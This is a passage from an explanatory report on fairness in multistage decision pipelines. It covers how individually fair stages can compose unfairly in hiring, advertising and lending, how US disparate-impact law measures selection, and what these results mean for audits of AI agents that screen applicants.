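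If everyone applies twice, the chance of at least one acceptance in the first group is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. In the second group, half the applicants still have a chance of 1 and the other half have a chance of 0.75, for an average of 0.875. Parity no longer holds, although nobody changed how they treat any applicant.

Dwork and Ilvento describe this failure as partly a technicality, because no two people's chances have moved further apart. The strongest and weakest applicants had chances of 1 and 0.5 and now have 1 and 0.75. Individual fairness therefore still holds, and the group averages differ only because a second chance helps people less if they were already certain of a place. The college could restore parity by giving everyone at this level the same chance, but that would mean ignoring real information about who is stronger. An auditor who compares only group rates will see a gap of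 about six percentage points and can't tell whether it has this harmless cause.

Parity between men and women can also hold while a subgroup is excluded. Suppose sellers of household goods outbid everyone else to show ads to new mothers. A recruiter notices that its job ads reach too few women and raises its bids on women until the ads reach men and women at equal rates. The sellers still outbid it for new mothers, so the extra ads go to women without small children. The ads now pass a check for gender parity, but new mothers still don't see them. The recruiter may have no data on who is a parent, and in some places may not be allowed to collect it.

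### Choosing a team, then promoting from it

In many real processes, unlike the examples so far, a person's chances at a given stage depend on who else is there. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study a company that first hires a team and later promotes or pays people according to how they compare with their teammates. They require both stages to be fair, meaning that similar candidates must have similar chances of joining the team and, within any team, similar members must get similar scores.

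These two requirements together guarantee very little. Suppose 100 equally qualified candidates belong to twenty fixed teams of five, and the company hires one team at random. Everyone has a 5% chance, so the hiring is fair. The manager then promotes everyone if the company hired team 7 and no one otherwise. This rule treats everyone within a team the same, so it meets its requirement too. But anyone hired with team 7 is certain to be promoted, while an equally qualified person hired with team 8 has no chance.

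How unfair this is depends on which people are compared. Among all 100 candidates, members of team 7 have a 5% chance of being promoted and everyone else has none, a gap that may look small. Among people who get the job, the gap is 100%. When promotion comes long after hiring, Dwork and colleagues suggest comparing the people who got the job, since new employees will judge their offers by their prospects of promotion. When an interview directly follows résumé screening, comparing all candidates may be enough.

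A more realistic example has two teams of five and a promotion rule that favours the most qualified members as far as fairness within the team allows. Alice and Frank both have a qualification of 0.8, but Alice has a 35% chance of promotion and Frank has a 57% chance. Alice's team includes another person at 0.8 and one at 0.7, while Frank's nearest rival, George, is at 0.6. George has a 36% chance, compared with 25% for Bob, who is on Alice's team and is better qualified than George.

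This can harm a minority even if the company has no bad intentions. Suppose it has had trouble keeping talented minority employees and decides to hire them into the same teams so they can support each other. They then compete with each other for promotion, while talented people from the majority are each the strongest member of a weaker team. If the company instead puts each talented minority employee on a weaker team, they do well in promotions. But if it bases bonuses on the team's average performance, they earn less than equally talented colleagues on stronger teams. Nobody can tell whether a hiring policy is fair without knowing how the company will later reward people.

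Simple audits miss this unfairness because they look at each stage by itself. The hiring auditor finds that equally qualified people had equal chances, and the promotion auditor finds that each manager treated similar teammates alike. Both are right, but neither examined who worked with whom, which is where the evidence lies. Comparing the average quality of the teams can miss the problem too. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that pairs every minority member of a team with a slightly better majority member. Minority and majority employees then work in the same teams, so the average quality of their teams is the same, but the minority employees are rarely the best candidates for promotion. The researchers also give a practical method for building such a scheme while keeping the hiring stage fair, which suggests that a malicious company could do it fairly easily.

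Unfairness is much easier to limit when the repeated decisions are about the same thing. If two students each apply independently to n fair colleges, the gap between their chances can grow to at most n times the distance between them, since each application adds at most one distance. Dwork and colleagues call this graceful degradation and compare it to the way privacy losses add up in differential privacy. Two equally good students who send the same applications always have equal chances, because the distance between them is 0. The members of teams 7 and 8 were also equally good, and the gap at each stage was 0, but two stages were enough to make their prospects as different as possible. A company therefore can't solve the problem by setting a stricter limit on the gap at each stage.

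### Repairs and what they cost

For competing tasks, Dwork and Ilvento propose a method called RandomizeThenClassify. The web page picks one of the advertisers at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and asks only that advertiser whether it wants to bid. If the odds are even, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The method works for any fair classifiers because it multiplies every visitor's chance for a task by the same probability, which can only shrink the gaps between visitors' chances. The page can do this without the advertisers sharing data or changing anything.

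The method leaves the slot empty more often. Under the original auction, Ana saw some ad with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.6. Those probabilities fall to 0.65 and 0.35, so the page shows them a third fewer ads on average. In the simulation with pizza and seminars, the method lost about half of the benefit that the separate classifiers would have produced. Raising every student's chances by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%. A commercial website would be unlikely to accept such losses voluntarily.

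When a company has to select a fixed number of people, such as ten from a hundred, a fair classifier that works down a list until it has ten gives those at the bottom little chance. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of loan software that sorts applications by surname. Adams and Alvarez get loans before anyone considers Zhang and Zou, even if the loan officer never sees the names.

PermuteThenClassify solves this by shuffling the list, then applying the classifier to one person at a time until all the places are full. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, it accepts all of them. This is fair because any order of the list is as likely as the same order with two people swapped. Neither person has an advantage from position, so any difference in their chances of acceptance is one that the classifier itself allows.

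If the classifier is so strict that it accepts only about three of the hundred people, this method gives about seven of the ten places to whoever is last in the shuffled list. A second method, WeightedSampling, avoids this by choosing among whole teams and giving stronger teams better odds. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from a hundred, so computing the odds directly is impractical.

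When people arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, the company can still choose fairly if it knows how many will come. If they arrive in random order, it can use PermuteThenClassify without the shuffle. If someone else controls the order, it can randomly pick ten positions in the queue beforehand, which is fair but no better than a lottery. But if someone else controls the order and nobody knows how many will come, no method is fair. The method must fill ten places and only ten people might come, so it has to accept the first ten. If an eleventh person then arrives, there is no place left, even if they are just as good as the first ten.

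Some additional requirements also rule out any fair method. For example, a college might have to give half of its ten places to students who can pay full fees. Suppose only five applicants can pay, and each of them is matched by five equally talented applicants who can't. All five who can pay get in, while the other 25 have an average chance of one in five. Some equally talented applicants therefore have chances that differ by at least 0.8, and no reordering or shuffling can change that. The college has to relax either the requirement or the rule that equally talented applicants should have similar chances.

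Dwork and colleagues propose a more ambitious repair for teams, which aims to let a company hire fairly now without locking in its pay and promotion rules for years. The company states a family of rules it might use later, described by how much a person's score may depend on the team. The hiring method must then give similar people similar chances of joining teams that those rules would treat alike. If it does, the whole process is fair, up to a constant factor, under every rule in the family.

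How hard this is depends on the family. If later scores ignore teammates, any fair hiring method works. In a broader family, teammates can affect scores, but replacing one member of a team with a similar person must give the newcomer a similar score. This requirement excludes the rule that promotes only team 7, since a team with one equally good substitute would get nothing. For this family, PermuteThenClassify is good enough when the comparison covers all candidates. Another method is designed to protect the people who get the job. It tosses a weighted coin for each candidate, draws the team at random from those whose coin came up heads, and starts again if there are too few.

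Under either method, a company can't plan the make-up of a team. It might want three engineers, a designer and a product manager, and get five engineers. A third family, in which scores depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team, allows more planning, but the company must hire roughly similar shares of each quality level, with larger differences allowed only between levels that are further apart. Some families have no robust hiring method at all. The guarantee holds only while later managers stay within the family the company chose, so somebody has to check the managers' rules as well as the hiring.

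### Parts that look unfair

The reverse also happens. A component that looks discriminatory by itself may be what makes the whole system fair.

In the example of Ana and Ben, where the grocery service wins all ties, the slot is free for the recruiter with probability 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. If the recruiter now bids on Ana every time the slot is free, but on Ben only a quarter of the times it is free, each of them sees the job ad with probability 0.2 (0.2 × 1 for Ana and 0.8 × 0.25 for Ben). An auditor who looked only at the recruiter's bids would find that it treats two equally qualified people very differently, but would be wrong to demand a change, because both are equally likely to see the ad.

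Dwork and Ilvento prove a general version of this. If everyone has some chance of reaching a stage, and that stage alone decides the outcome, a fair classifier can correct for people's unequal chances of reaching it. It finds the person least likely to reach the stage and randomly skips others so that everyone is equally likely to be considered. In their example, a school holds football trials before orchestra auditions, and anyone who makes the team has to miss the orchestra. The orchestra can adjust for this as long as no student has more than a 50% chance of making the team.

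The correction can require a large reduction, because it brings everyone down to the level of the person least likely to arrive. It also requires knowing how likely each person is to arrive, which may be a competitor's secret or private information about the people themselves. If the grocery service stops advertising, the recruiter's bids become unfair in practice, because Ana would see the job ad every time and Ben a quarter of the time.

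This makes auditing harder, because a company accused of discrimination could claim that its odd-looking rule makes up for something elsewhere in the system. The claim is easy to make and may be true, so the auditor should ask for the arrival rates and calculate the final chances. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that classifiers come with a description of the conditions they were designed for, including who is expected to arrive and in what order, though they warn that this description may reveal private information.

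### Several accurate models and one set of weights

Later work extends the argument to systems that combine the predictions of several models. *From Models to Systems* (2024), by Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, some of them at LinkedIn, studies websites that recommend jobs. One model predicts whether a user will click on a job, another predicts whether the user will apply, and the site adds up the predictions using the same weights for everyone. Fairness here means that different groups of users benefit equally from the recommendations, which is a different standard from individual fairness.

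Accurate models can still serve one group of users badly. In one example, a job site uses one model to predict clicks and another to predict applications, and both are perfectly accurate. Users click on job A with probability 0.9 and apply for it with probability 0.1. For job B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. One group of users mainly wants to browse attractive jobs, and another wants jobs worth applying for. If the site gives most weight to clicks, it shows everyone job A. The browsers get what they want, but the second group sees a job they apply for 10% of the time instead of one they would apply for 60% of the time.

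Hsu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in benefit between users who look the same to the site but belong to different groups. One part of the bound shrinks as the models become more accurate. The rest depends on how far the site's weights are from what each group wants, and better models don't remove it. An upper bound doesn't prove that a particular site has a gap, but it helps show where to look for one. Hsu and colleagues propose choosing the weights through experiments on the whole system, with a penalty for differences between groups. They treat each visit as independent, but acknowledge that one bad experience may drive a user away for good.

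### What carries over to agents

None of these proofs depends on how a component reaches its decisions. A classifier can be a formula, a committee or a language model, as long as each person has some probability of a yes. The results therefore apply to an AI agent whenever it makes such decisions about people.

An agent that screens job applications, for example, may have 500 to read and be unable to compare them all at once. If it reads them in batches of twenty and passes on the best two from each, its process is like the one with teams. A strong applicant in a strong batch may be rejected while weaker applicants from other batches advance, even if every comparison within a batch was fair. If the batches follow the order in which applications arrived, or applicants' universities, the same kinds of people may keep facing the toughest competition. The company can have an ordinary program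 shuffle the applications before the agent sees them, which costs almost nothing and gives equally good applicants the same chance of an easy batch. Shuffling also helps when an agent works down a list and stops once it has enough names.

The assumption that the two colleges decide independently is harder to carry over. If both use the same language model, and it reacts to an application the same way each time, they will make the same decision about each student. The chances in that example then stay at 0.1 and 0.3 however many applications the students send. The gap doesn't grow, so individual fairness holds, but the weaker student loses the benefit of a second opinion. Real systems probably fall between full independence and identical decisions, and an auditor who multiplies probabilities as if the decisions were independent can err in either direction.

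The theorems also treat probabilities as known. An agent's log contains one yes or one no for each applicant, which is little evidence of the applicant's chance of getting a yes. Testers can estimate the chances by running the agent many times on pairs of similar applications, but they still need someone to decide which applications count as similar.

The guarantee for hiring under a family of later rules also depends on an assumption by Dwork and colleagues that the company doesn't choose its scoring rule in response to the particular people it has hired. Their model excludes, for example, a manager who switches to equal bonuses after learning that the largest one would go to someone the company dislikes. An agent that reads a shortlist before deciding how to rank the people on it could do the same. To rely on the guarantee, a company would have to fix the ranking rule before the agent sees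 the shortlist and have a separate program apply it.

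## Auditing a hiring process stage by stage and as a whole

Individual fairness depends on people's chances, which an auditor can only estimate. Most hiring audits compare groups instead, because an employer's records usually show how many people from each group applied and how many passed each stage. An auditor can use these counts to calculate each group's selection rate at each stage and for the whole process, but the stage rates and the overall rates can lead to opposite conclusions.

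### Three stages at 80%

A common US standard is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Stewart uses a three-stage hiring process to show that every stage can meet this standard while the whole process does not. In the version below, 1,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a protected group apply. Each stage passes 50% of the majority applicants who reach it and 40% of the protected applicants.

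| Stage | Majority group left | Protected group left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Résumé screen | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skills test | 250 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Interview | 125 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.512 |

The employer hires 12.5% of the majority applicants and 6.4% of the protected applicants. Three auditors who each checked one stage would all report a ratio of 0.80 and find nothing wrong, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.512.

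Unlike the example of the two colleges, this calculation doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each percentage describes only the people who reached that stage. Multiplying such percentages always gives the overall rate. Stewart points out that any threshold below 100% has the same weakness. To guarantee 80% overall with the same threshold at every stage, a three-stage process needs a ratio of about 0.93 at each stage, and a five-stage process needs about 0.96.

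Like the divided spending budget, the stricter limit rejects some acceptable processes. If the ratios are 0.85, 1 and 1, the whole process has a ratio of 0.85, but the first stage fails a limit of 0.93. An employer can avoid this by keeping a running product of the ratios, as in the last column of the table. This is a check with memory, and an agent that runs all three stages could update it from its own log.

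A ratio above 1 at one stage can make up for a ratio below 1 at another. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company with 90 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants, which interviews 20 people and hires two. If it interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, it can expect to interview 15 majority and 5 minority applicants. If it then hires from both groups at the same rate, it can expect to hire 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. It can expect the same result if it interviews both groups at the same rate and then hires minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate.

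But suppose the company triples the minority's interview rate and then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate. The expected hires are 1.8 from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, in proportion to the groups' shares of the applicants, so the extra interviews haven't changed the expected hires. An auditor who saw only the interview list would think the company was favoring minority applicants. Bower and colleagues also warn that a later stage can't always correct an earlier one. A company that interviews one minority applicant can hire at most one, however much its final decision favors minority applicants.

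### When the stages look for different things

Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified, and the people who screen résumés may disagree with the interviewers about that. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills for the job but a poor résumé, because nobody taught them to write a good one. By the screen's standard, this candidate is not qualified for an interview, despite being qualified for the job.

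Suppose groups A and B each include 100 people who could do the job well. Of these, 90 in group A and 50 in group B have a good résumé. The résumé screen passes everyone with a good résumé and rejects everyone else. The interview then picks out exactly the remaining candidates who could do the job. An auditor of the screen finds that people with good résumés always pass, whichever group they belong to. An auditor of the interview finds the same for people who can do the job. But the company hires 90 of the 100 qualified people in group A and only 50 of the 100 in group B.

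Both stages treat the groups exactly equally by their own standards, so no small gaps have built up here. The problem is that a good résumé is a poor stand-in for the ability to do the job, much as health costs were a poor stand-in for the need for care. One could therefore call this a screen with the wrong rule rather than a composition failure, but whoever runs the screen may have done exactly what their contract required. Bower and colleagues note that judging the screen by the final job standard makes sense when one organisation controls both stages, but that often none does.

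An auditor who judges the screen by the job standard will easily see the problem, because the screen passes 90% of the qualified people in group A and 50% of those in group B. Bower and colleagues prove that when both stages use the job standard, their ratios multiply, as they do in the table. Here the ratios are 0.56 and 1, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.56.

In practice the auditor can't calculate that 0.56 from the company's records. The company never interviews the people its screen rejects, so it doesn't know which of them could have done the job. Its files show 140 qualified people, all of them hired, and nothing about the other 60. To estimate how many qualified people it is missing, the company would have to interview a random sample of those the screen rejected, preferably without telling the interviewers which candidates had been rejected.

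### When fair stages do make a fair whole

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that local fairness implies global fairness for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their theorem requires the selection rates to be exactly equal at every stage, and for equal opportunity it also requires every stage to use the same definition of a qualified person. If half of the qualified people in each group pass the screen, and a third of those pass the interview, then a sixth of the qualified people in each group get the job. The process in the table isn't covered because its rates are unequal, and the résumé example isn't covered because its standard changes. (The theorem concerns group rates, so it doesn't conflict with the example of the teams, where equally good individuals ended up with very different prospects.)

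An auditor can define local fairness by comparing the people who reached a stage, or by comparing outcomes up to that point for all the original applicants. Emelianov and colleagues show that these definitions are equivalent when the rates have to be exactly equal, but not when a ratio of 80% is enough. The interview in the table passes under the first definition, with a ratio of 0.80 among the people it considered, but fails under the second, with a ratio of 0.512 among everyone who applied. An auditor who reports that a stage "passed" should therefore say which comparison they made.

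The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and an employer interviews 40 from group A and 20 from group B, then hires 10 from each. The process as a whole satisfies demographic parity because 10% of each group is hired, but applicants from group B are half as likely to get an interview.

An employer might prefer this if it leads to better hires. Emelianov and colleagues measured how much better by comparing the most precise selections possible under each requirement, where precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. The price of local fairness is the precision of the best globally fair selection divided by that of the best locally fair one. It reached 1.6 in some of their tests, which is the ratio you would get if 80% of the people selected were good choices under global fairness but only 50% were under local fairness. The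 paper describes this as a 60% reduction in precision, but a fall from 80% to 50% is a reduction of 37.5%.

They also found that when only the final outcome had to be fair, the groups' first-stage selection rates differed by as much as 0.6 (for example, 80% of one group and 20% of the other getting through).

Those are the worst cases, and in most tests at least one of the two numbers was small. The results depended heavily on when the selector learned which group each person belonged to. A selector who knew from the start could be fair at both stages with little loss of precision, although the best globally fair selection was then often very unequal at the first stage. A selector who found out only at the second stage had to be cautious at first. This increased the precision lost to local fairness, but it also kept the globally fair selection closer to fair throughout. Emelianov and colleagues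 connect this to the debate about removing gender from CVs. If the only requirement is a fair final outcome, hiding gender early tends to make the early stages fairer too.

The researchers used census records, criminal defendants' records and loan records, not hiring data. They reduced each person to a few yes-or-no features, split the features into two artificial stages and assumed that the selector knew exactly how likely each type of person was to be a good choice. The figures of 1.6 and 0.6 show that the drawbacks can be large, but an employer shouldn't expect those numbers in its own process.

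### Equal shortlists at eight technology firms

Some employers try to hire more women by putting equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) simulated this policy using records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. They trained one model to predict from a résumé who would pass the initial screen and another to predict who would pass the first interview. They then used the models' scores to create equal shortlists for jobs where most applicants were men.

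On average, women made up 31% of the applicants for these jobs, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the people who passed the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. About half of the increase on the shortlist remained after the first interview. Parasurama and Ipeirotis call the improvement modest. Ten percentage points is still a worthwhile gain, but a firm that expected half of its new engineers to be women would be disappointed.

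The women's share falls after the shortlist even if the interviewer is unbiased. Because fewer women apply, the screen has to go further down the list of women than the list of men to find equal numbers, so the women on the shortlist have lower screening scores on average. If the interviewer looks for the same qualities as the screen, more women than men will fail the interview. If the two agree perfectly, an equal shortlist has no effect on who gets the job. If the interviewer looks for unrelated qualities, the women do as well as the men and their share stays at 50%.

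At these firms, the estimated correlation between the screen's scores and the interviewer's averaged 0.43. It was 0.35 for legal and public relations jobs and 0.49 for finance and accounting. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest that the screen and the interviewer agree more often on technical skills because these are easier to judge from a résumé. If so, equal shortlists help women least in some of the jobs that have the fewest women.

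An audit of such a process could go badly wrong. Suppose the averages described a single job. Equal numbers of men and women reached the interview, and 59% of those who passed were men, so the women's pass rate was 0.69 of the men's. That is below 80%, and an auditor would probably suspect the interviewer, who in the simulation held everyone to the same standard. But over the whole process, women rose from 31% of applicants to 41% of successful candidates. Their selection rate was about one and a half times the men's, so an auditor who looked only at the total would conclude the process was unfair to men. To find out what had happened, the auditor would need the rates for both stages and the shortlisting rule.

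Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting equal numbers of men and women who would do about equally well with the interviewer. In their simulations, this led to a higher share of women among the hires than six other methods did, with little loss of quality. The firms' records didn't include job performance, so the researchers also had to simulate the candidates' true quality. They assumed that interviewers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the policy, but acknowledge that this may be wrong.

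Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that US law prohibits hiring quotas, which is why many firms adjust the shortlist instead. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores for men and women on employment-related tests. Setting separate thresholds on an algorithm's scores may break that rule, so a firm should get legal advice first.

A company can also apply the fairness requirement to the whole process from the start. Parasurama and Ipeirotis mention an algorithm from *Multi Stage Screening* (2022), by Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, that satisfies equal opportunity across an entire selection pipeline. In the résumé example, the company could equalise the groups by interviewing only five in nine of the people in group A with good résumés. Fifty qualified people from each group would then reach the interview, but the company would lose 40 good candidates. Or it could interview four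 in five of the people in group B with poor résumés, which would bring 90 qualified people from each group to the interview, along with many people who can't do the job. Both methods treat people with similar résumés differently because of their group, so they have the same legal problem as separate cutoffs. Replacing the résumé with a short work sample for everyone might be simpler.

The records from these firms also show why a single job is hard to audit. On average, about 36 people per job passed the screen, seven passed the first interview and two received offers. A ratio based on two offers means very little, so an auditor has to combine many jobs, but combining them carelessly can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose an employer accepts 10% of applicants for sales jobs, which attract 400 men and 100 women, and 2% for design jobs, which attract 100 men and 400 women. It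 accepts men and women at the same rate within each type of job. Yet in total it accepts 42 of 500 men and 18 of 500 women, so the acceptance rate for women is 0.43 times the rate for men. The auditor should compare men and women within each type of job before averaging the comparisons.

### When one language model writes for another

In some hiring systems, one language model summarises each résumé, and another model or a recruiter uses the summary to make a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name affects such summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from official descriptions of occupations and matched them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with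 three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

Mean length differed between groups by less than one word, and mean tone by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also changed little with the name. The fourth sentence varied more, mostly in rare, extreme cases and especially in the three open-weight models.

Nghiem and colleagues then had a language model act as the employer. When the summary included the evaluative sentence, particular groups were no longer consistently disadvantaged, but changing the name could still change the decision in either direction. Suppose 1,000 applicants each apply twice with the same résumé, once under a name from each of two groups. If 50 of them succeed only under the first name and 50 only under the second, the groups have identical selection rates, and the process passes any test of demographic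 parity. But it clearly fails the standard of individual fairness, because 100 people's results depended on their name.

Hiding the name from the second model may not remove the name's effect. In this study, 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. A model that read only the summary would usually see no name, but the summary's wording might still depend on the name. An auditor who tested the second model alone would have no name to change, and could truthfully report that the model never uses names. To find any effect, the auditor has to change the name on the résumé and compare the final decisions. The auditor should also run the same résumé twice under the same name, as Nghiem and colleagues did when they tested the summaries, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

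Evidence on such pipelines is still limited. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. An employer can run the same test on the models it uses, with its own job descriptions.

### What US law measures

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group. If a plaintiff shows this effect, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

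The 80% standard, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people.

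Under the guidelines, an employer should first check the whole hiring process for adverse impact. If there is any, the employer should examine the individual stages. If there isn't, the agencies usually won't ask for that. The agencies would therefore notice the process with an overall ratio of 0.512. A plaintiff in court has a harder task because the statute generally requires them to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer could reply that every stage meets the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this reply is weak because the difference between 50% and 40% at the screen is far too large to be chance. With 100 from each group, chance could explain the gap at every stage and even the overall gap.

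Under an exception in the statute, a court may treat a whole process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. This could matter for an AI agent that reads, scores and ranks applicants in a single run, since there may be no separate stages to examine.

The guidelines may not remain in force much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that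 the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

This would leave the law on disparate impact in place. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The résumé screen that rejected half of group B's qualified people would have trouble passing that test, although it treated everyone with a good résumé alike.

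A separate EEOC proposal may matter more to auditors than the fate of the four-fifths rule, because it would end the federal requirement to keep the records needed to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, nobody can calculate the ratio for a stage or for the whole process. The National Law Review article advises employers to keep the records anyway, since they may need them to defend themselves in court.

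In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse an unfair stage. Candidates for permanent jobs as supervisors in a state agency first had to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 White candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 White candidates (14%). Black candidates did better overall, and the state argued that this was a complete defense.

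The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects individuals, and that the people who failed the test had lost their chance of promotion whether or not other members of their group did well later. They could therefore challenge the test, and the state would have to show that it was related to the job. The dissenting judges replied that if a claim is based on group statistics, the employer should be able to answer it with group statistics for the whole process. The dissent has a point about consistency, but the majority's view better fits the rejected candidates' position, since other people's promotions don't help someone who fails an irrelevant test.

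The ruling limits how far an employer can rely on global fairness. If the most precise globally fair selection passes 80% of one group and 20% of the other at the first stage, the people rejected there can challenge that stage, even if the final rates are equal.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to individual automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can do poorly in the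 audit and still comply, though the published figures could help a plaintiff under Title VII.

Under certain conditions, an employer can also rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, so the published ratio may poorly reflect the outcomes for its own applicants. An employer that uses one tool for résumés, another for a skills test and a third to score interviews has to publish results for each tool, but not for the three together. If each tool has a ratio of 0.80, the combined ratio is 0.512, but job applicants won't find that figure in any of the three summaries.

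## Auditing lending, where one model's output feeds the next decision

A loan application, like a job application, goes through a series of decisions, each usually relying on a number from an earlier stage. Lending is easier to audit than hiring in one respect, because a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. An auditor can then compare the initial prediction with the outcome.

### Who decides at each stage

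| Stage | What it settles | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Who sees an offer | Advertising systems and the lender's mailing lists |
| Application | Which lender considers the person | The applicant, sometimes with a dealer or broker |
| Credit score | How risky the person looks | A scoring company's model, using credit bureau files |
| Approval | Whether the person gets a loan | The lender's model, a loan officer, or both |
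| Price | The interest rate | The lender's formula, sometimes with a dealer's markup |
| Repayment record | What later lenders will learn | The borrower's payments, as the lender reports them |

An online lender may automate both approval and pricing. Car loans often involve two companies, as Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021) explain in *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*. The buyer applies at the dealership, and the dealer sends the application to a lender. The lender decides whether to approve it and gives the dealer a minimum interest rate, which the buyer never learns. The dealer can then charge a higher rate and share the extra profit with the lender.

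The last stage feeds back into the third, because the repayment record goes into the file used to calculate the next credit score. Landlords, insurers and employers use these scores too, as Blattner and Nelson (2021) note in *How Costly is Noise?*, so an error in a score can affect much more than one loan.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US fintech platform that lends online and uses automated models to approve and price its loans. They had the monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They also had every variable in the platform's risk model, which outside researchers rarely get. The platform doesn't record race or sex, so it estimated them from applicants' names and, for race, their location.

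They read US law as barring lenders from charging groups different prices unless creditworthiness explains the difference, so they defined any other price gap between groups as discriminatory. They tested for such gaps by comparing the profits on loans to each group, an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to every group should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more has paid too much for its risk.

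Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable prices relative to their risk, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the gaps, and neither accounted for them. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have sought lower returns from safer groups. But its average targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, which would have produced the opposite pattern. Black and male borrowers might also have been better at turning down expensive offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had accepted the first offer.

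The remaining possible explanation was the risk model. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates fit this pattern, since among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This is good but indirect evidence that the platform's model made the same errors, and Coots and colleagues conclude only that these errors explain the profit gaps at least in part.

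### Three audits of the same loans

Such an error gets into the price even when the pricing formula is correct. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, wants a 5% return and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. Its risk model estimates that two people each have a 10% chance of default, so the lender charges both 16.7% interest, because 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05. If the first person's true risk is 8% and the second's is 12%, loans to people like the first will return 7.3% and loans to people like the second 2.7%.

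An auditor who examined only the pricing rule would take the risk estimates as given and check whether people with equal estimates paid equal rates. A uniform formula passes that test. A more thorough auditor might compare people who match on every variable the platform uses. Coots and colleagues point out that this auditor would correctly find that race and sex had no direct effect.

Black borrowers paid an average interest rate of 20.2% and White borrowers 19.4%, a smaller gap than the difference in their defaults would justify. Women paid about the same as men, 19.6% against 19.7%, although they defaulted less. An auditor who compared only the average rates, without the repayments, would reach a different conclusion, because lenders would seem to discriminate against Black borrowers and to treat women and men equally.

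Even this audit didn't cover the whole process. A lender could reject qualified minority applicants and still correctly price the loans it did make, and the profit test would not detect those rejections.

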